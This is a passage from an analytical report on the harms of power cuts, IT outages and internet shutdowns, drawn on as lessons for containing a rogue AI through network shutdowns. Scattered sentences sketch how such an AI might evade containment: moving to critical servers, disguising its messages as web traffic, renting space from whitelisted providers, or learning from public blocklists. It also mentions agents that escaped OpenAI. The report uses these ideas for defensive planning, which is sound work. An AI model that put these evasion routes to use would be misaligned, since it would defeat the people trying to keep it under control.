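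A rogue AI that obtained such a map could move to the servers officials would be most reluctant to switch off, and a human attacker could use it to choose targets. Governments could reduce these risks by keeping each sector's records separate and offline, though someone would then have to combine them quickly in an emergency.

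## Power cuts and system outages: harm within hours and days

Officials planning a shutdown would need to know who depends on the service and how long they can manage without it. Sanctions studies are little help with this because they use yearly death rates. Power cuts and computer failures are more useful, since they begin at a known time and many countries record deaths by the day.

| Event | Duration | Who lost service | Method | Estimated harm |
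|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York blackout, August 2003 | Up to about 29 hours | Over 8 million people | Statistical model of daily deaths | About 90 extra deaths |
| Blackout in Spain and Portugal, April 2025 | About 10 hours | Over 50 million people | Recorded deaths compared with a forecast | 147 or 167 extra deaths in Spain over three days; none detected in Portugal |
| Ransomware attacks on US hospitals, 2016–21 | Up to three weeks | 163 hospitals | Comparison with hospitals not under attack | Deaths among patients already in hospital up by about a third |
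| CrowdStrike failure, July 2024 | Mostly under 6 hours, sometimes over 48 | At least 759 US hospitals | Scans of hospital systems over the internet | 239 patient-facing services down; effect on patients not measured |
| Optus failure, Australia, September 2025 | About 14 hours | 605 emergency calls | Company and official inquiries | 455 calls failed; two deaths linked |

### Deaths in two large blackouts

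The 2003 blackout hit part of Canada and much of the north-eastern United States, including all of New York City. *Lights Out*, by Brooke Anderson and Michelle Bell (2012), estimates that the blackout caused about 90 extra deaths in the city, using a model of daily deaths that accounted for season and weather. The review *Health Effects of Coastal Storms and Flooding in Urban Areas* reports this as a rise of 28%. Accidental deaths more than doubled, while other deaths rose by 25%. Accidents cause few deaths on a normal day, so most of the extra deaths must have been from illness. The risk of death stayed high for the rest of August, which suggests that the blackout did not only kill people who would have died within days anyway.

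The evidence from Spain is weaker. *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage* (García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) used data from the country's routine monitoring system, which recorded 3,630 deaths over the three days from 28 April, 147 more than the 3,483 expected. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 35 fewer deaths than expected to 330 more. The researchers also compared 162 days from the same weeks in five other years. Eleven had a larger three-day excess, so a rise like this can easily happen without a blackout.

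A second study, *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* (Konstantinoudis and Riou, 2026), estimates 167 extra deaths in Spain over the same three days, with an interval of 28 to 300. The researchers trained a model on deaths from 2010 to 2024 in 22 regions of Spain and Portugal, and allowed for temperature, public holidays and the pandemic. They describe the increase in Spain as 2.4%, but 167 is about 4.8% of the deaths the monitoring system predicted, so their percentage is probably wrong. In Portugal they estimate six extra deaths, with an interval from 65 fewer to 73 more.

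Over the whole week, excess deaths in Spain fell to 72 and were no longer distinguishable from zero. Konstantinoudis and Riou suggest that some very frail people died a few days earlier than they would have without the outage. They also point out that including days when the power was back on makes any effect harder to see. Both teams found most of the extra deaths among women, but one found the clearest rise among people aged 65 to 84 and the other among those over 84.

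Officials confirmed only eight deaths from the blackout, seven of them in Spain. If either statistical estimate is about right, the official count missed most of the deaths. The blackout also disconnected Spain's civil registries from the monitoring system for several days, and the figures arrived late. A government that shut down a network to contain an AI could similarly lack timely data on the harm just when it had to decide whether to continue the shutdown.

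Estimates for other outages vary widely. Smaller power cuts in New York between 2002 and 2014 were associated with 2% to 6% more deaths over the following one to three days. For a typhoon that cut power around Tokyo in 2019, Konstantinoudis and Riou cite an 11% rise, but *Heat-related mortality and ambulance transport after a power outage*, a study of the Tokyo area, reports little effect on mortality. These studies do not provide a single death rate per hour of blackout.

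### What kills people in a blackout

Power cuts kill some people by stopping the medical devices they depend on. In Alzira, near Valencia, a 46-year-old woman died during the 2025 blackout after her home ventilator lost power. *Blackout in Spain* (Castro-Delgado, Azeli et al., 2025) describes how patients who relied on such devices went to hospitals, or waited for ambulances to take them, and crowded the emergency departments.

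Others die from what they use in place of grid power. Petrol generators and fuel-burning heaters can fill a closed room with carbon monoxide, and candles can start fires. Such causes account for four of the eight confirmed deaths in Spain and Portugal. A public warning about generators costs almost nothing, but it has to go out while phones and televisions still work.

In some areas of Spain, calls to 112, the emergency number, also failed to connect. Phone masts went dead at different times, depending on their batteries and whether they had generators. Landlines were less help than they used to be, because fibre-optic lines have been replacing copper ones, which work better in a power cut. The ambulance service in Asturias received slightly fewer calls than usual, and Castro-Delgado and colleagues suspect that this was because people could not get through. Ambulance crews who did get a call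 found traffic lights out, and most petrol stations could not pump fuel. No ambulance service in Spain had a plan for a blackout.

*Power Outage Preparedness and Concern among Vulnerable New York City Residents* reports that the 2003 blackout in New York stopped lifts and the pumps that supply drinking water to buildings of more than six floors. An older person on the fifteenth floor might have had to choose between going without water and carrying it up the stairs. Researchers think physical strain, closed pharmacies and slower ambulances may all have contributed to the deaths.

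Weather makes a large difference, and Spain and Portugal were lucky to lose power on a mild spring day. In February 2021, millions of homes in Texas lost electricity during a winter storm. The state's health department counted 246 deaths from the storm and the power failures, most of them from hypothermia. Heat can be just as dangerous. After Hurricane Irma in 2017, twelve residents of a nursing home in Hollywood, Florida, died after its air conditioning lost power, the first of them about three days into the outage. *Association of Power Outage With Mortality and Hospitalizations* found that Florida nursing homes that lost power had roughly 25% more deaths in the week after the hurricane than homes that kept it. This comparison is better than most because both groups went through the same storm, although the homes that lost power may also have suffered more damage.

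### How backups run out

New York had about eleven extra deaths per million people in its 2003 blackout, and Spain had three or four in its 2025 blackout. New York's blackout lasted up to three times as long, but the weather and buildings also differed, so we can't conclude from these two events that deaths rise in proportion to a blackout's length. The way backups work is a good reason to doubt it.

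The table gives rough times at which common backups fail. The figures for oxygen concentrators are from Castro-Delgado and colleagues. The others, including the one for oxygen cylinders, are rough typical values that vary widely from place to place.

| Time without power | What fails |
|---|---|
| At once | Home oxygen concentrators, which usually have no battery; lifts; traffic lights; most fuel pumps; water pumps in tall buildings |
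| 2 to 8 hours | Portable oxygen concentrators; many phone masts; cold storage in a household fridge |
| About a day | Smaller oxygen cylinders; water pressure, where tanks drain and nobody can refill them |
| 2 to 4 days | Generators that get no new fuel; the health of kidney patients who miss dialysis |
| A week or more | Stocks of everyday medicines at home and in pharmacies |

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 people in a region depend on oxygen at home. Of these, 100 have no backup, 600 have a battery that lasts six hours, and 300 have a cylinder that lasts a day. A five-hour power cut leaves 100 people without oxygen, and a seven-hour cut leaves 700. Nobody else runs out until 24 hours, when the last 300 do. Extending a cut by two hours can therefore leave more people without oxygen than extending it by another sixteen. Two four-hour cuts would also be much safer for these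 patients than one eight-hour cut, provided they could recharge their batteries in between.

The failures also make each other worse. If the local phone mast fails at about the same time as the battery in a patient's medical equipment, the patient cannot call for help. A hospital with two days of diesel still needs staff who can get to work and a supplier who can deliver more, and the supplier needs working pumps, roads and a way to take payment.

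Harm can also slow as people move in with relatives who have electricity, hospitals set up rooms where patients can plug in their equipment, and neighbours check on each other. These responses work best when the outage is small enough for help to arrive from outside the affected area.

### When computers fail but the lights stay on

#### Ransomware in hospitals

Ransomware is malicious software that locks an organisation's computers until it pays a ransom. An attack can leave a hospital with electricity but without patient records, scans or test results, much as a network shutdown might. In *Hacked to Pieces*, Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay (2026) linked a database of attacks to claims from Medicare, the US public insurance programme that mainly covers people over 65. According to their abstract, reproduced in the Marginal Revolution blog post *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals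 and Patients* (2026), deaths rose by an estimated 34–38% among patients already in hospital when an attack began.

In an earlier draft, McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay looked at 74 attacks on 163 hospitals between 2016 and 2021. Patients in hospital on any given day tend to be sicker than those who have recently gone home, so a simple before-and-after comparison would exaggerate the harm. The researchers therefore made the same comparison at hospitals that were not under attack and subtracted the difference.

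The draft's estimate depends on the comparison group. Compared with other hospitals in the same state, deaths rose by 21%, which narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. Compared with hospitals that were attacked later, they rose by 36%. If about 37 of every 1,000 patients would normally have died, a 21% rise means that an attack added about eight deaths. The increase was larger in the most disruptive attacks, at 36% to 55%, and larger still for Black patients, at 62% to 73%.

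In the draft, deaths in hospital rose, but deaths within 30 days of discharge did not. This may be because some patients died sooner than they otherwise would have, or died in hospital instead of at home or in a hospice. The attacks clearly reduced care, though. In the first week, patient numbers fell by 17% to 25%, and Medicare revenue from outpatient scans fell by 44%.

Nearby hospitals took in nearly all of the emergency patients, and McGlave and colleagues found no rise in deaths there, but the extra patients can still delay care. *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US* (Dameff, Tully and colleagues, 2023) covers two emergency departments near hospitals that were under attack for a month. Visits rose from 6,114 before the attack to 7,039 during the attack and recovery. Patients waited longer, and more of them left without seeing a doctor.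 In a regional network shutdown, the neighbouring hospitals would be offline too, so deaths might rise by more than these studies suggest.

In 2017 the WannaCry attack forced five English hospitals to divert emergency patients, but *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* found no reported increase in mortality. The paper describes deaths as a crude measure of harm to patients. The harm from a delayed cancer scan, for example, would not show up in that month's deaths.

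#### The CrowdStrike update

On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike, the security company that later helped OpenAI with its escaped agents, sent out a faulty update that crashed millions of Windows computers. Tully, Rao and colleagues were already scanning US hospital systems over the internet for a project to detect ransomware. Their paper, *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (2025), found disruption at 759 of 2,232 hospitals.

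The researchers then tried to identify each of the 1,098 services that had gone down. More than half either had no clear relevance to patients, such as donation pages and test systems, or couldn't be identified. But 239 dealt directly with patient care, including health records, scans and monitors for unborn babies. The study measured only whether the systems could be reached from outside, so it can't show whether staff found workarounds or anyone was harmed.

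CrowdStrike broke the computers remotely, but somebody had to go to each one to fix it. Most of the hospital services were back within six hours, but a few took more than two days. If a command disabled computers to stop a rogue AI, people might also have to repair each one in person and check that no copy of the AI remained.

#### Optus and the missing emergency calls

An outage can also be hard to notice. Shortly after midnight on 18 September 2025, the Australian phone company Optus and its contractor Nokia began a network upgrade that shut down equipment without redirecting the calls that used it. RNZ (2025) reported that ordinary calls went through by another route, but calls to Triple Zero, Australia's emergency number, failed. The network therefore still seemed to be working for most customers.

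Optus and Nokia took 13 hours to understand what was wrong. Five people told an Optus call centre that they could not reach Triple Zero, but the call centre did not pass on the warnings, according to AAP's account of an independent review. Staff at an operations centre also dismissed early alerts as a side effect of the upgrade.

Early reports linked four deaths to the failure, according to ACS. Optus now accepts a link to two, and coroners are still investigating, according to The Point's *Triple Zero should be brought under government control, Senate inquiry recommends*. The failure may not have caused even those two deaths, because an ambulance might not have arrived in time even if the call had connected. Australia's communications regulator has taken Optus to court over 1,005 alleged breaches of its emergency-call duties (ACMA, 2026).

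Engineers hurrying to isolate part of a network to contain an AI could make the same mistake. If they placed a test call to the emergency number after each step, they would discover it within minutes.

### The outages of November 2026

In November 2026 a series of failures hit email, air travel and banking in the United States. The best documented began on 12 November, when Microsoft's Outlook and other applications stopped working for many users around the world. Governments, courts, universities and Britain's National Health Service reported problems, according to ABC News' *Microsoft Outlook outage impacts governments, courts, hospitals and universities* (2026). Anthropic, a leading AI company, also depended on another company's systems, and said the outage had affected some services involving its chatbot Claude.

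Unity Health Toronto, a hospital network, declared a "Code Grey" during a Microsoft outage because staff had trouble sending and receiving email. Aguilar (2026) reported in *‘Code Grey’ declared at Toronto hospital network amid Microsoft outage* that the network told patients with urgent needs to phone. The network said the outage did not affect patient care. There is no reliable evidence that the outage killed anyone, and an absence of deaths is plausible because it mainly stopped email.

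The timing of the outages led people to suspect an attack or a rogue AI. Microsoft said that neither hackers nor AI agents were responsible. *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, said on 17 November that officials had found no cyberattack or coordinated foreign operation. The administration also says the outages were not linked. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) attributes most of the year's major cloud failures to software bugs, hardware limits and cooling problems. Officials would have to tell such failures apart from a rogue AI before ordering a shutdown.

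### California's planned power shutoffs

California's electricity companies deliberately cut power to large numbers of people to stop their lines from starting wildfires. In a dry, windy autumn, a gust can break a line or blow a branch onto it, and a spark can start a fire that destroys a town. In November 2018 a Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) line started the Camp Fire, which killed 85 people. PG&E had warned customers that it might cut the power, but decided not to.

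The state's regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission, was cautious about such shutoffs at first. In 2009 it rejected a plan from San Diego's electricity company because the company had not shown that the benefits outweighed the harm to the public. In 2012 it accepted that the company had the legal authority to cut power when safety required it, subject to review afterwards. In 2018 it extended its rules on notice and reporting to the state's other large private utilities.

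#### The trigger and the warning

PG&E's published criteria for cutting power in 2019 included humidity of 20% or less, sustained winds above about 25 miles an hour with gusts above 45, dry vegetation and reports from staff on the ground. The company made the final decision, and no single measurement determined it.

Under rules from May 2019, utilities were supposed to warn emergency services, hospitals and other critical facilities two to three days before a power cut where possible. They were supposed to warn other customers one to two days before, and again in the last few hours. Such warnings are feasible because forecasters can usually see dangerous winds coming. Authorities would probably have much less notice of a rogue AI, and a public warning might help it to escape.

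#### The shutoffs of October 2019

On 9 October 2019 PG&E began cutting power to about 729,000 customer accounts, and later that month it cut off more than 900,000. An account can cover a whole household or building, so many more people than that lost power. PG&E's website crashed under the demand for information, and some of its online maps were wrong.

The shutoffs also cut phone service. On 28 October, more than half the mobile phone sites in Marin County, north of San Francisco, were down. Some people therefore lost both electricity and their means of calling for help when fire danger was high.

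PG&E used a register called Medical Baseline to find customers who needed electricity for their health. It tried to reach them by phone and message, and sent staff to their doors if they did not respond. But the register came from a programme designed to give people with medical equipment cheaper electricity. To be listed, they had to know about the programme, apply and get a medical practitioner to certify their need. Tenants were also easy to miss if their landlord held the account.

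Even people on the register did not always get a warning. The Commission later found that PG&E had failed to give about 50,000 customers advance notice of that autumn's shutoffs, including about 1,100 in the Medical Baseline programme. It penalised the company $106 million in 2021.

Deaths were hard to attribute to the 2019 shutoffs, as they are to other blackouts, and there is no well-established death toll. A man in El Dorado County who used oxygen died about 12 minutes after the power went off, but the autopsy found severe heart disease.

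Nobody knows exactly how many fires the power shutoffs prevented. During the first large shutoff, PG&E's inspectors found more than 100 places where wind had damaged equipment or created a hazard. Some of these could have started fires if the lines had been live. But on 23 October, PG&E cut power to local lines in part of Sonoma County while leaving a high-voltage line on, and that line started the Kincade Fire. Thousands of customers lost power, but a fire started anyway. Similarly, a partial network shutdown could cut off the public while leaving a route open for an AI.

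#### How the rules changed

In 2020 the Commission told utilities to restore power within 24 hours after dangerous weather ended, unless that was unsafe, and to open centres where people could charge their devices. It also dealt with phone outages, which the electricity companies could not have fixed themselves, by requiring mobile phone companies to have 72 hours of backup power in areas at high risk of fire.

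In 2021 the Commission found that the three largest private utilities had not properly weighed the harm of the 2019 shutoffs against the fire risk. Until they improved, it barred them from charging customers for revenue lost in future shutoffs. Utilities have a strong motive to cut off too many people because they would face huge claims if they started a fire. Having to bear the lost revenue themselves gave them a reason to cut off fewer.

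PG&E also installed switches that divide its lines into smaller sections, so that it could leave more customers connected during a shutoff. Its largest shutoff in 2020 affected roughly 350,000 accounts, little more than a third as many as the largest in 2019, though differences in the weather explain part of the drop.

In 2021 PG&E added a second method, adjusting the equipment on many lines to switch them off automatically within a fraction of a second when something touches them. This is close to the circuit-breakers that Gruetzemacher recommends for AI accidents. PG&E reported that fires started by the protected lines fell by about two-thirds in 2022. But the new settings caused hundreds of outages in their first months, and customers, including people on home oxygen, got no warning.

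## Internet cut-offs: Russia and Iran

A network shutdown could harm the public much less than a blackout, because an internet provider can block one website or one kind of traffic and carry the rest, while a power line supplies everyone connected to it. In practice, blocks aimed at a few targets have affected many other people, and governments that left part of the internet running have not reliably left the parts people needed most.

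### Ukraine's request to disconnect Russia

On 28 February 2022, four days after Russia invaded Ukraine, Fedorov (2022), Ukraine's minister of digital transformation, wrote to ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates the internet's naming system. The system works like a directory in which a computer looks up a name, such as a bank's web address, to get the number it needs to reach the bank's server.

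According to Digital Watch's *Ukraine asks ICANN to cut Russia off from the domain space*, Ukraine asked ICANN to revoke the Russian domain endings .ru, .рф and .su. It also asked for help revoking the security certificates that let a browser check it has reached the real site, and for Russia's root servers, which hold copies of the top level of the domain name directory, to be shut down. Ukraine also asked RIPE NCC, which allocates internet addresses in Europe, the Middle East and parts of Central Asia, to withdraw its Russian members' right to use their addresses.

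ICANN's chief executive, Göran Marby, refused on 2 March, replying that ICANN existed to make the internet work, "not for its coordination role to be used to stop it from working". Its rules gave it no power to disconnect a country's domains by itself, and he thought doing so would permanently damage trust in the system.

RIPE NCC (2022) also refused, saying that neither its members' policies nor Dutch law allowed it to take such action alone. It doubted that deleting the Russian entries would have much immediate effect inside Russia, because network operators decide for themselves how to route traffic. The deletion would also have made it harder for operators everywhere to see where traffic came from and decide what to block. Responders to a rogue AI would need the same records to find out whose network it was using.

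### The open letter on internet sanctions

RIPE NCC replied on 10 March. On the same day, about 35 signatories, mostly network specialists but also three members of the European Parliament, published the open letter *Multistakeholder Imposition of Internet Sanctions* (2022). They agreed that disconnecting a whole population was disproportionate, and that it would cut Russians off from information that might turn them against the war and leave them with whatever their government chose to tell them. Civil society groups that wrote to President Biden also feared that cut-offs would hurt Russians organising against the war (Access Now, 2022).

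The open letter's signatories also assessed each of Ukraine's requests and found that most would harm civilians more than the army. The table summarises their reasoning on these requests and on two measures Ukraine had not asked for.

| Measure | Effect on the Russian military | Effect on other people |
|---|---|---|
| Revoking .ru and the other endings | Little, because its networks probably don't rely on outside directory servers | Sites used almost entirely by civilians become very hard to reach |
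| Revoking security certificates | Little, because the state can get replacements | Customers of banks and charities are more exposed to crime |
| Disabling root servers in Russia | None, because anyone can set up another copy | None |
| Withdrawing internet addresses | Little, because the holder can go on using them | Conflicts if the registry gives the same addresses to someone else |
| Marking the military's routes as invalid (not requested) | Some networks automatically stop carrying its traffic | Operators may abandon a security system that protects everyone |
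| Voluntary blocklists (the letter's proposal) | Depends on how many operators use them | Little, if the lists are accurate |

Network operators already subscribe to lists of addresses and names that spammers or malware use, and their equipment blocks these automatically. The signatories proposed a similar list for sanctions, maintained by a new group that would decide by consensus after open discussion. They suggested starting with the Russian military and its propaganda organisations. Bill Woodcock, who runs the non-profit Packet Clearing House, told other network operators that the lists would be empty 99% of the time (Woodcock (2022), in *The role of Internet governance in sanctions*).

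Some operators objected. Randy Bush worried about engineers setting themselves up as "legislature, police, judge, and jury", and about the long-term effects of centralising that power. Woodcock answered that engineers already did this every day with spam and malware, and that none of the dozens of competing lists was in charge. Mel Beckman called it "a colossal mistake to weaponize the Internet". Woodcock replied that they agreed about the danger, since the letter also opposed cutting off countries. In another exchange, Knodel (2022), in *Censorship*, objected that the proposal lacked consensus and that its supporters had ignored its effects on more important political negotiations.

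Bush's objection is the hardest to answer. Engineers can usually agree on what counts as spam, but whether a broadcaster is a propaganda organ is a political judgement. A rogue AI might be an easier case, because few people would defend its right to a connection. But a list that took days of discussion would be useless against an AI that changed addresses every few minutes, and the AI could learn from a public list which addresses responders had found.

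The Internet Society, a non-profit that promotes an open internet, opposed all calls to exclude Russia from the internet. In *Why the World Must Resist Calls to Undermine the Internet*, Sullivan (2022) argued that the internet was still the best hope for communication among the world's peoples. In April the Internet Society (2022) asked governments to exempt internet infrastructure from sanctions where necessary.

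#### What became of the blocklist

By August 2022 the plan had become more modest. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON*, Woodcock was presenting the Internet Sanctions Project, which would turn governments' own sanctions lists into data that providers' equipment could read. This mostly avoided Bush's objection, because governments would choose the targets. It also met a practical need, since an official list might name a company without giving its internet address.

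Few operators seem to have used either version. *Internet Sanctions on Russian Media* (Kristoff, Müller and colleagues, 2024) found no evidence of wide deployment. One of the researchers, Niels ten Oever, had signed the open letter, so the team had no obvious reason to understate uptake.

The EU's ban on the Russian state broadcasters RT and Sputnik began in March 2022. The EU told its member states what to block but gave little guidance on how, and internet providers blocked the sites in very different ways. Most only changed their own DNS servers, which look up the addresses of websites, so users could get round the block by switching to a public server such as Google's. About three-quarters of the networks that blocked RT's main site gave users no explanation. Copies of the banned sites appeared, and providers in Austria blocked the Spanish-language copies while providers in Spain did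 not. Some German providers also kept blocking sites after the regulator had removed them from its list.

Blocking a site's IP address worked best but was rare, perhaps because many sites can share one address. A weaker block might fail to contain a rogue AI, which needs only one provider to leave a route open, but blocking the AI's IP address might cut off every other customer who shares it.

RIPE NCC refused Ukraine's request but must still obey EU sanctions, and its records show how often a name on a sanctions list matches the wrong organisation. By April 2025 it had received 1,785 alerts about possible matches. It had confirmed that only 13 involved organisations whose sanctions applied to its services, and had cleared 1,648 as false matches, exempt or otherwise not covered (RIPE NCC, 2025). Because the law allows no grace period, RIPE NCC treats every possible match as sanctioned until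 its staff have checked it (RIPE NCC, 2026). In the meantime, the matched organisation cannot obtain new addresses or transfer the ones it has. Most businesses can tolerate that delay, but a clinic suspected of hosting the rogue AI could not wait weeks to be cleared.

### Microsoft's seizure of the No-IP domains

In 2014 Microsoft tried to block roughly 20,000 malicious addresses provided by No-IP, an American company, and accidentally cut off millions of others. No-IP gives people a fixed name for a home or office computer whose numeric address keeps changing. Its customers' names share a small number of domains, so a legitimate customer and a criminal might both have names ending in no-ip.org.

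Criminals were using No-IP names to control computers infected with two families of malware. Boscovich, a lawyer at Microsoft, wrote that the company had detected these more than 7.4 million times in a year. On 19 June 2014 Microsoft asked a federal court in Nevada for control of 23 No-IP domains, and the court agreed a week later. Microsoft's servers would then answer every request for a name in those domains, and were supposed to divert traffic for the malicious names and pass on the rest.

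When Microsoft took over No-IP's domains on 30 June, its servers failed to pass on traffic for the names it had not targeted. Nearly five million names stopped working, and 1.8 million customer websites and devices became unreachable, according to No-IP's *Details on Microsoft Takeover* (2014). Neither figure is a count of people, because one customer can have several names or devices. EFF, a digital-rights group, puts the number of targeted names at just over 18,000, and No-IP says Microsoft cited 22,000, so on either count the seizure cut off more than 200 innocent names for every targeted one.

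Some of the customers described the effects in comments under No-IP's announcement. One used cameras to check on an infirm mother who lived alone. Another ran a small company whose customers could not reach its phone system for several days. The comments are unverified, but a free service for hobbyists can also have users who look after vulnerable people.

Microsoft said on 1 July that everything was working again, which No-IP disputed. Microsoft began returning the domains the next day. The last users were back online after nearly a week, according to *No-IP Domain System Users Return Online After Microsoft Takedown* (Lemos, 2014). Microsoft blamed a technical error and accepted that No-IP had not knowingly helped the criminals.

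Microsoft had asked the court to hear the case without notifying No-IP, arguing that the criminals would move elsewhere if they found out. EFF accepts that this was perhaps a good reason not to notify the criminals, but not a good reason to exclude No-IP, which could have told the judge how many innocent customers it had. Microsoft's filing had left open whether No-IP had any innocent customers. The EFF writer was a No-IP user who lost service, so he was not neutral, but Microsoft's later statement supports him. In it, Microsoft said that No-IP took "immediate corrective action" once it saw the evidence.

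Warning the provider is riskier when the target is an AI that may be able to read the provider's email. Responders could instead phone or meet a named person there. They should also test any replacement system with realistic traffic before redirecting users to it. Microsoft's plan was designed to be narrow and might have worked if its servers had handled billions of requests a day.

### Russia's approved lists

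Since 2025 Russian authorities have repeatedly cut off mobile internet in whole regions, officially to stop Ukrainian drones from using the phone network to navigate. During many of these cuts, phones can still reach services on a government "white list". According to dekoder's *Whitelist (Internetzensur)* (2026), an entry in a German reference work on eastern Europe, the authorities used to block particular sites, but since about 2024 they have increasingly restricted connections by default and let through only what they have approved.

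#### Who chooses the services

By November 2026 the white list had more than 900 services, according to *Шадаев заявил о близости предела для расширения «белого списка»* (2026), a report in the business newspaper Kommersant. The Ministry of Digital Development compiles the list from popular Russian sites and proposals from federal and regional authorities, and the security agencies must agree to it. The list includes the search company Yandex, the marketplaces Avito and Ozon, the government's online services and SBP, a system for instant bank payments.

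Some of these are valuable in an emergency, because people who can still make payments can buy food and medicine. But a small clinic is unlikely to be popular enough to qualify, so it would presumably need an official to propose it.

The minister, Maksut Shadayev, acknowledged part of this problem, saying that the ministry had to consider practical need as well as popularity because some services, such as the platforms that run electric vehicle charging stations, have few users but are necessary for daily life (Говорит Москва's *В Минцифры назвали количество включённых в белый список интернет-ресурсов*). He also said that the list was near its technical limit because phone operators could not handle an endless one. The ministry is still working out an orderly procedure for adding services. It would have been easier to add the necessary services first, while the list had plenty of room.

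#### What the lists omit

Foreign services are the most obvious gap. Suppose a sensor on a diabetic child's arm sends readings to a parent's phone through a server in another country. If the server isn't on the list, the parent gets no warning when the child's blood sugar falls, even though the phone can still open a shopping site. This can happen without anyone choosing to block the device, because everything off the list stops working by default.

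In October 2026 a Russian phone blog complained that half of a user's apps would not open during a cut, though this figure was an impression rather than a measurement, and that the criteria for the whitelist had been unclear (androidinsider.ru's *Новые правила в белых списках* (2026)). Another writer for the blog lost electricity at home on 21 May and tried to keep working through a phone connection, as he had in earlier power cuts, but this time it didn't work (androidinsider.ru's *Белые списки интернета в России* (2026)). Many people use mobile internet as a backup when something else fails, so cutting it can turn a minor fault into a serious one.

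#### Whether they work

The lists keep some services available but are less good at blocking everything else. In August 2026 the ministry began acting against approved sites that carried banned content, including advertisements for VPNs, which people use to get around blocks (Meduza, *Russia’s Digital Development Ministry tries to crack down on banned sites*, 2026). It contacted hosting companies and other firms whose systems many websites share.

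If officials approve a shared system, they avoid the No-IP problem of cutting off innocent users, but they may let in anyone else who rents space there. A rogue AI with a stolen credit card could rent a server from an approved company, and an exemption for the whole company would also protect the AI.

It is also unclear whether the cuts achieve their military purpose. Drone attacks on Russia continued after the cuts began, but the attacks might have done more damage without the cuts. Even if the cuts do little against drones, the authorities have a reason to keep them, because the lists also push people towards services that the state can control.

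### Iran's shutdowns

#### Web pages but little else: June 2025

Iran severely restricted its population's internet access for several days in June 2025, during a twelve-day war with Israel. *Iran's Stealth Internet Blackout* (2025) tested which kinds of traffic still got through. Lookups of website addresses and ordinary web traffic generally did, so a computer in Iran could connect to Google. Connections to Instagram and Telegram failed because a filter read the site's name at the start of each connection and then cut the connection.

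Almost all other traffic was blocked without an error message. This included common VPNs, a channel that many internet-connected devices use to report readings, and the channel that engineers normally use to log in to a distant server. An Iranian programmer with a foreign client might therefore have been able to read the client's website but not repair it.

This kind of filter leaves the web working but can disrupt hospitals and utilities, because much of the traffic they depend on is not web traffic. Planners could easily underestimate this harm, and the people who use that traffic may not know what it is called. A rogue AI could probably get past the filter by disguising its messages as ordinary web traffic.

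#### The shutdown of January 2026

On 8 January 2026, during nationwide protests, Iran imposed a much harsher shutdown. *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown* (2026) reports that the authorities at first cut international connections, landlines and even the National Information Network. That network was the country's main backup, built to keep domestic services running without the global internet.

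The shutdown eased gradually. On 27 January users reported that more VPNs were working, but traffic was still about a quarter of its earlier level nearly three weeks after the cut. WhatsApp, which had mostly worked before the shutdown, remained blocked afterwards. The researchers describe the result as an "allowlist" policy, under which only approved users and services have access.

| Cut-off | What still worked | What failed |
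|---|---|---|
| Russia, mobile internet cuts | Services on the approved list, more than 900 by November 2026 | Most other services on mobile connections |
| Iran, June 2025 | Web traffic to sites that were not blocked | VPNs, remote logins, Instagram, Telegram |
| Iran, from 8 January 2026 | About 3% of measurement probes got an answer | International connections, the domestic network, landlines |
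| Iran, late January 2026 | About a quarter of normal traffic | Most of the global internet, including WhatsApp |

With the phones and both networks down, patients might have been unable to call an ambulance or pay for medicine by card, and clinics might have been unable to see records stored elsewhere. Connection data cannot show how often any of this happened. Mortality statistics would not show this either, because security forces killed thousands of protesters that month. The shutdown also made those killings harder to document, which was probably one of its purposes.

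#### Access for officials and chosen businesses

Some Iranians have "white" SIM cards, which give them unfiltered internet access. In November 2025 the social network X began showing which country people used their accounts from. This revealed that some officials and journalists were using X directly from Iran, where ordinary people need a VPN to open it. Iran had also approved rules that year to give selected online businesses better access than the public.

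The harshest phase of the January shutdown was a partial exception to this pattern, because the authorities cut off the privileged SIM cards too. The 3% of probes that still got an answer may have reached connections reserved for government bodies, but the researchers warn that these answers may equally have been measurement errors. When the authorities began to restore service, they again had to choose who would get it first.

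A two-tier system of internet access can also prolong a shutdown. Officials whose phones still work have less reason to restore access quickly, and they may not hear from shopkeepers who have lost their online orders. Businesses that pay for special access may come to prefer the restrictions because their competitors are offline.

### Measured effects and cost estimates

The connection figures from Iran are measurements, and other researchers can repeat such tests. The large sums that appear in news reports about shutdowns are usually estimates of a very different kind. A typical method multiplies a few national averages:

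cost = GDP per day × digital share of the economy × share of connections lost × days

Suppose a hypothetical country has a GDP of $1 billion a day, 6% of it digital. If it loses 75% of its connections for 20 days, the formula gives a cost of $900 million. This calculation uses no observed losses. It assumes that online business falls by the same percentage as traffic, that every lost sale is lost for good, and that a breakdown in online services costs the rest of the economy nothing.

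The estimate depends heavily on those assumptions. If customers make half of the missing purchases after the shutdown, the cost is $450 million. If each lost dollar of digital business also stops a dollar of business elsewhere, for example because a factory cannot pay a supplier, the cost is $1.8 billion. The second figure is four times the first, although both rely on the same evidence. Some estimates add a multiplier for these knock-on losses, but the size of the multiplier is also uncertain.

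The formula also leaves out almost all harm to patients. A failed emergency call barely reduces GDP, even if the caller dies. Officials who compared an AI's threat with the economic cost of a shutdown could approve one that did little economic damage but killed people. To measure the effects, they would need records of completed card payments, emergency calls and hospital visits during the shutdown and on similar days without one.

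### Who keeps a connection

In both countries, the government decided which connections to keep, and its choices benefited itself and those it favoured. Iranian officials got unfiltered phones. In Russia, government bodies can propose services for the list of those that stay online, while the apps ordinary people use have to be popular enough to be included. Saddam Hussein's government similarly used exemptions under Oil-for-Food to benefit itself and its favourites.

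A democratic government might choose more fairly who stays connected, since Russia and Iran are authoritarian states that also use shutdowns to control information. But it could still favour some users without intending to, because an official compiling a list in a hurry will think first of the systems they use themselves, and large companies know whom to call. Some people, such as ambulance dispatchers, do need privileged access to run the emergency response, but a minister does not need it to use social media.

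A service's popularity is a poor measure of how much people need it. Suppose a shopping site has 20 million users, and a service that passes on alerts from heart monitors has 20,000. A list ordered by popularity would put the shopping site far ahead, although most of its users could wait. If a day without alerts would put one in 1,000 of the heart patients in serious danger, 20 people would be at risk.

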